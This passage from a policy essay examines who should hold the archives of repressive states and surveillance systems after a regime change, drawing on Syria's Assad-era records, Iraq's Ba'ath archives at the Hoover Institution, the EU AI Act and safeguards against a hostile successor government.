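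Syria has not settled who should keep the records. In June 2026 Ahmad Korabi, a lawyer who helped draft the new constitutional declaration, listed three candidates: the interior ministry, the national commission for missing persons and the national commission for transitional justice. The interior ministry had been the most involved so far. That month the foreign ministry asked foreign governments and organisations to share their Syrian records with the national institutions. Korabi wants the future transitional justice law to punish anyone who refuses.

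Holders abroad have reasons to keep a copy of the records even if they agree to hand them over. In spring 2026, Syria's commission for missing persons had no premises of its own and was working inside the foreign ministry (Justice Info, *Syria: a Commission for the Missing*, 2026). Around 19 gigabytes of that ministry's documents, most of them from after Assad's fall, appeared on a Telegram channel (Enab Baladi, *19GB Leak Exposes Syrian Foreign Ministry Data*, 2026). The commission has since created a programme for families to register and begun meeting them around the country (Amer, *Meeting with the families of the missing in Aleppo*, 2026).

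The custodian may also want to document some groups' crimes more than others'. A Syrian human rights group counted about 181,000 people still detained or missing in August 2025. Assad's forces had held about 160,000 of them, and other forces the rest. Former leaders of Hay'at Tahrir al-Sham, the rebel group that led the offensive and once ran its own prisons, took over the interior ministry. JFL's *Draft Transitional Justice Law in Syria*, an analysis by a rights group, criticises the draft law for concentrating on the former regime's violations. A copy of the records abroad is therefore useful even if the new government means well towards Assad's victims.

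### Iraq's archive in California

Iraq's secret police files stayed in foreign custody for much longer. Kurdish rebels seized 18 tons of them in March 1991, and Saddam Hussein's army then returned to crush the revolt, according to the Hoover Institution's *Register of the Hiẓb al-Ba'th al-'Arabī al-Ishtirākī in Iraq*. The files eventually went to the United States. Montgomery and Brill's *The Captured Bathist State Records from the 2003 Iraq War* describes their return to Baghdad in 2005 for the trial over the Anfal, Saddam's campaign of mass killing against the Kurds. The danger to the files was clear because the people who had written them were coming back with an army, and moving them kept the evidence out of those people's hands until a court could use it.

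The archive of Saddam's Ba'ath Party is a harder case. In 2003 the Iraq Memory Foundation, co-founded by the writer Kanan Makiya, found about five million pages in the party's Baghdad headquarters. Many were dull letters between the party and the ministries. Others were reports from ordinary Iraqis accusing their neighbours of criticising Saddam, according to Daily Sabah. As sectarian violence grew, Makiya agreed with the occupation authorities to send the archive to the United States, and in 2008 it went to the Hoover Institution at Stanford University.

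It was reasonable to fear that an armed group would use the denunciations in the records as a list of people to kill. But the Iraqi academic Saad Eskander led a campaign against the records' transfer to the Hoover Institution, as *The Hoover Institution's Documents Return to Iraq* (Ameadi, 2020) recounts. American and Canadian archivists called the transfer a possible "act of pillage" and demanded the records' return to Iraq, War on the Rocks reports. Hoover let researchers read the digitised files on its premises, which was little use to families in Iraq looking for missing relatives.

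The archive's return depended largely on the career of Mustafa al-Kadhimi, another co-founder of the Iraq Memory Foundation. He became prime minister in May 2020, and on 31 August a US military plane flew the 48-ton archive home, according to Brill (2023). Kadhimi's security advisers had it moved at once to a secret location. Montgomery and Brill think they probably wanted to avoid the political trouble that followed in 2013, when the Pentagon sent back a far larger collection of 100 to 120 million pages. Arab News' *Return of Saddam-era archive to Iraq opens debate, old wounds* (2020) describes hopes that families would learn what had happened to their relatives, along with fears of new bloodshed.

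Seventeen years after its discovery, the archive was back in Iraq, but most Iraqis still couldn't read it. The Hoover Institution kept a full digital copy, open to readers in California and Washington. Foreign custody had preserved the evidence and kept it away from the militias, but it required the cooperation of an occupying army and left Iraqis with little say over the archive.

The Syrian centre's arrangement is better in most cases, because it left the originals in Syria and kept only copies. However, the centre's staff and Hoover's readers can open the files in their respective copies. Encrypting the copy and splitting the key would partly answer the complaint of pillage, because the foreign host could guard the records without being able to read them.

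### After the handover

International guidance mostly assumes that the successor government will act in good faith. The UN's principles against impunity, which the American lawyer Diane Orentlicher updated in 2005, call for penalties for removing, destroying, hiding or falsifying archives. Under the principles, a specific office should be responsible for each archive, and foreign states should share or return records. Victims should have access, as should accused people who need the files for their defence.

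The principles also give everyone the right to know whether their name is in the state's archives, and to challenge any information about them. The archive must keep the challenge with the document and provide both to anyone who requests the document. In Hungary, that would have put László Nógrádi's denial next to the card that lists him as an informant.

The Spanish archivist Antonio González Quintana wrote the archivists' guidance for UNESCO and the International Council on Archives in the 1990s. It advises new democratic authorities to take control of the repressive agencies' files as early as possible and make a detailed inventory. It also treats seeing one's own file as an individual right, called *habeas data*.

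Neither document is a treaty, and both predate the systems that now produce much of the data. A right to challenge a file does little to help someone dispute a risk score of 71 unless the custodian has also kept the model, its inputs and its error rates.

In Syria, records made under Assad continued to harm people under the next government. More than eight million people were on Assad's wanted lists for political reasons, according to The National's *Eight million Syrians were wanted by Assad regime for 'political reasons'* (2025). The interior minister cancelled more than five million travel bans in March 2025, but *Syria* (2025), a report by Syrians for Truth and Justice, found that border officers were still stopping Assad's opponents. One journalist entered the country without trouble and learned only on his way out that he had six notices against him in the computer system. An army defector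 left with a prosecutor's handwritten note.

The minister's decision covered bans issued by the security agencies, the army command and the Ba'ath Party, but not those issued by other bodies, such as ministries. Officials also excluded "security" cases without explaining what they were. People had no way to check whether they were still on the list, and no clear office to appeal to.

The situation has since improved. By November 2025 the ministry had processed about 8.3 million travel ban cases and cleared nearly five million people, according to Arab News' *Syria removes 5m people from Assad-era travel ban list* (2025). EUAA's *Returns from abroad* reports that people who came back have generally not suffered for having been on the old wanted lists. But the government could have spared many people these bans by freezing the list on the first day and enforcing only the entries that a proper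 court had confirmed. STJ recommends a similar rule for the border. Such a rule might let some real criminals leave, but that seems less harmful than continuing to punish Assad's opponents.

A bar on operational use, like the one in the Stasi Records Act, would keep police and intelligence officers from using the old files in their work. Such a bar is hard to reconcile with leaving the files at an interior ministry. Al-Ahmad wants the transitional justice commission to supervise the archive while the ministry protects and stores it. That may be the most realistic division of duties in a country that has never had a specialised national archive institution, but it would give the officers with the strongest motive to break the bar physical access to the files.

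The independent UN body for Syria's missing people, the IIMP, uses the information it receives only to find them and support their families. The Syrian government can't change that rule by decree. Inside Syria, a records custodian who refused an improper request would need a court to back them, but the president appointed all seven members of the constitutional court in July 2026, according to Human Rights Watch's *Submission to the Universal Periodic Review of Syrian Arab Republic* (2026).

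### The EU AI Act and vendor contracts

No single member state can repeal the EU's AI Act of 2024, which is an advantage over national rules. The Act bans building face databases by indiscriminately collecting pictures from the internet or security cameras. It also bans the police from using live face recognition in public places, except for purposes such as finding missing people, preventing terrorist attacks and locating suspects in serious crimes.

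The Act's rules for high-risk systems, which take effect in stages, should also help to preserve evidence. A system that identifies people at a distance must log when each search took place, which database it used, which image led to a match and who checked the result. Users must generally keep these logs for at least six months. That is too short for Dorota, whose case might not reach a court for years, unless somebody has the logs preserved before they are deleted.

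The EU AI Act is much weaker against a hostile government. It doesn't apply to systems used exclusively for national security, and a government that wants to watch its critics will probably call them a security threat. In 2025 Viktor Orbán's government let Hungarian police use face recognition on people at banned gatherings, including Budapest Pride, and rights groups argued that this broke the Act. The EU can take a member state to court, but cases are slow, and even a government that expects to lose can use the system in the meantime.

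Contracts with vendors can add protection because a foreign company may continue to obey courts in its home country. A good contract would forbid the vendor from training models on the footage and require it to delete its copies when the contract ends. It could also use the government's dependence on the vendor as a safeguard by letting the vendor suspend the service after a coup, provided that the search logs first go to a court or an outside archive.

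Suspending service works as a safeguard only where the vendor can reach the system, and NEC could not reach Hertfordshire's offline computer. A customer can also move its data before the vendor acts. In September 2025 Microsoft cut off some services to an Israeli military intelligence unit, after The Guardian reported that the unit was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls in Microsoft's cloud. By then the unit had reportedly moved the data elsewhere. The power to suspend service is also dangerous, because a vendor or its home government could use it against an elected government it disliked.

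### What a successor cannot repeal

A hostile successor with enough power can repeal any rule, including retention limits, archive laws and protections for the custodian's independence. This is the main objection to relying on safeguards, but it applies much less to those that depend on facts a government can't change by passing a law, such as the absence of a record or the location of a key.

| Measure | What a hostile successor can't undo | What it can still do | Cost to evidence |
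|---|---|---|---|
| No group markers | The blanks in old records | Ask people, or infer the answer | Discrimination is harder to prove |
| Short retention | Deletions already made | Stop deleting | Footage of police abuse goes too |
| Matching on a person's own device | The lack of a central face store | Start building one | Small |
| Split key, three holders abroad | Its lack of a third share | Put pressure on the holders | Courts must wait for three holders |
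| Sealed copy abroad | The copy's existence | Put pressure on the host | Small, if the host documents its handling |
| Published hashes | Proof that a file has changed | Destroy the file | None |

All of these measures protect only what happened before the handover, because a new government can keep the cameras running.

Legal rules still help against governments that are only partly hostile, or that care about looking lawful. American courts could stop the tax agency from handing over addresses in bulk because the administration was still defending itself in court. Even a rule that a government later repeals can be useful if the repeal must be public, because people then learn that their records are no longer safe.

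Suppose a hostile government replaces the one whose officer beat Dorota. Her identity-card template is on her own phone, the footage of her walk expired in the autumn, and the search log is stored abroad under a key split among several holders. The new police would have to start watching her from scratch. But to use the log against the officer, she would have to wait until three of the key holders trusted a court with it, and the officer might die before then.
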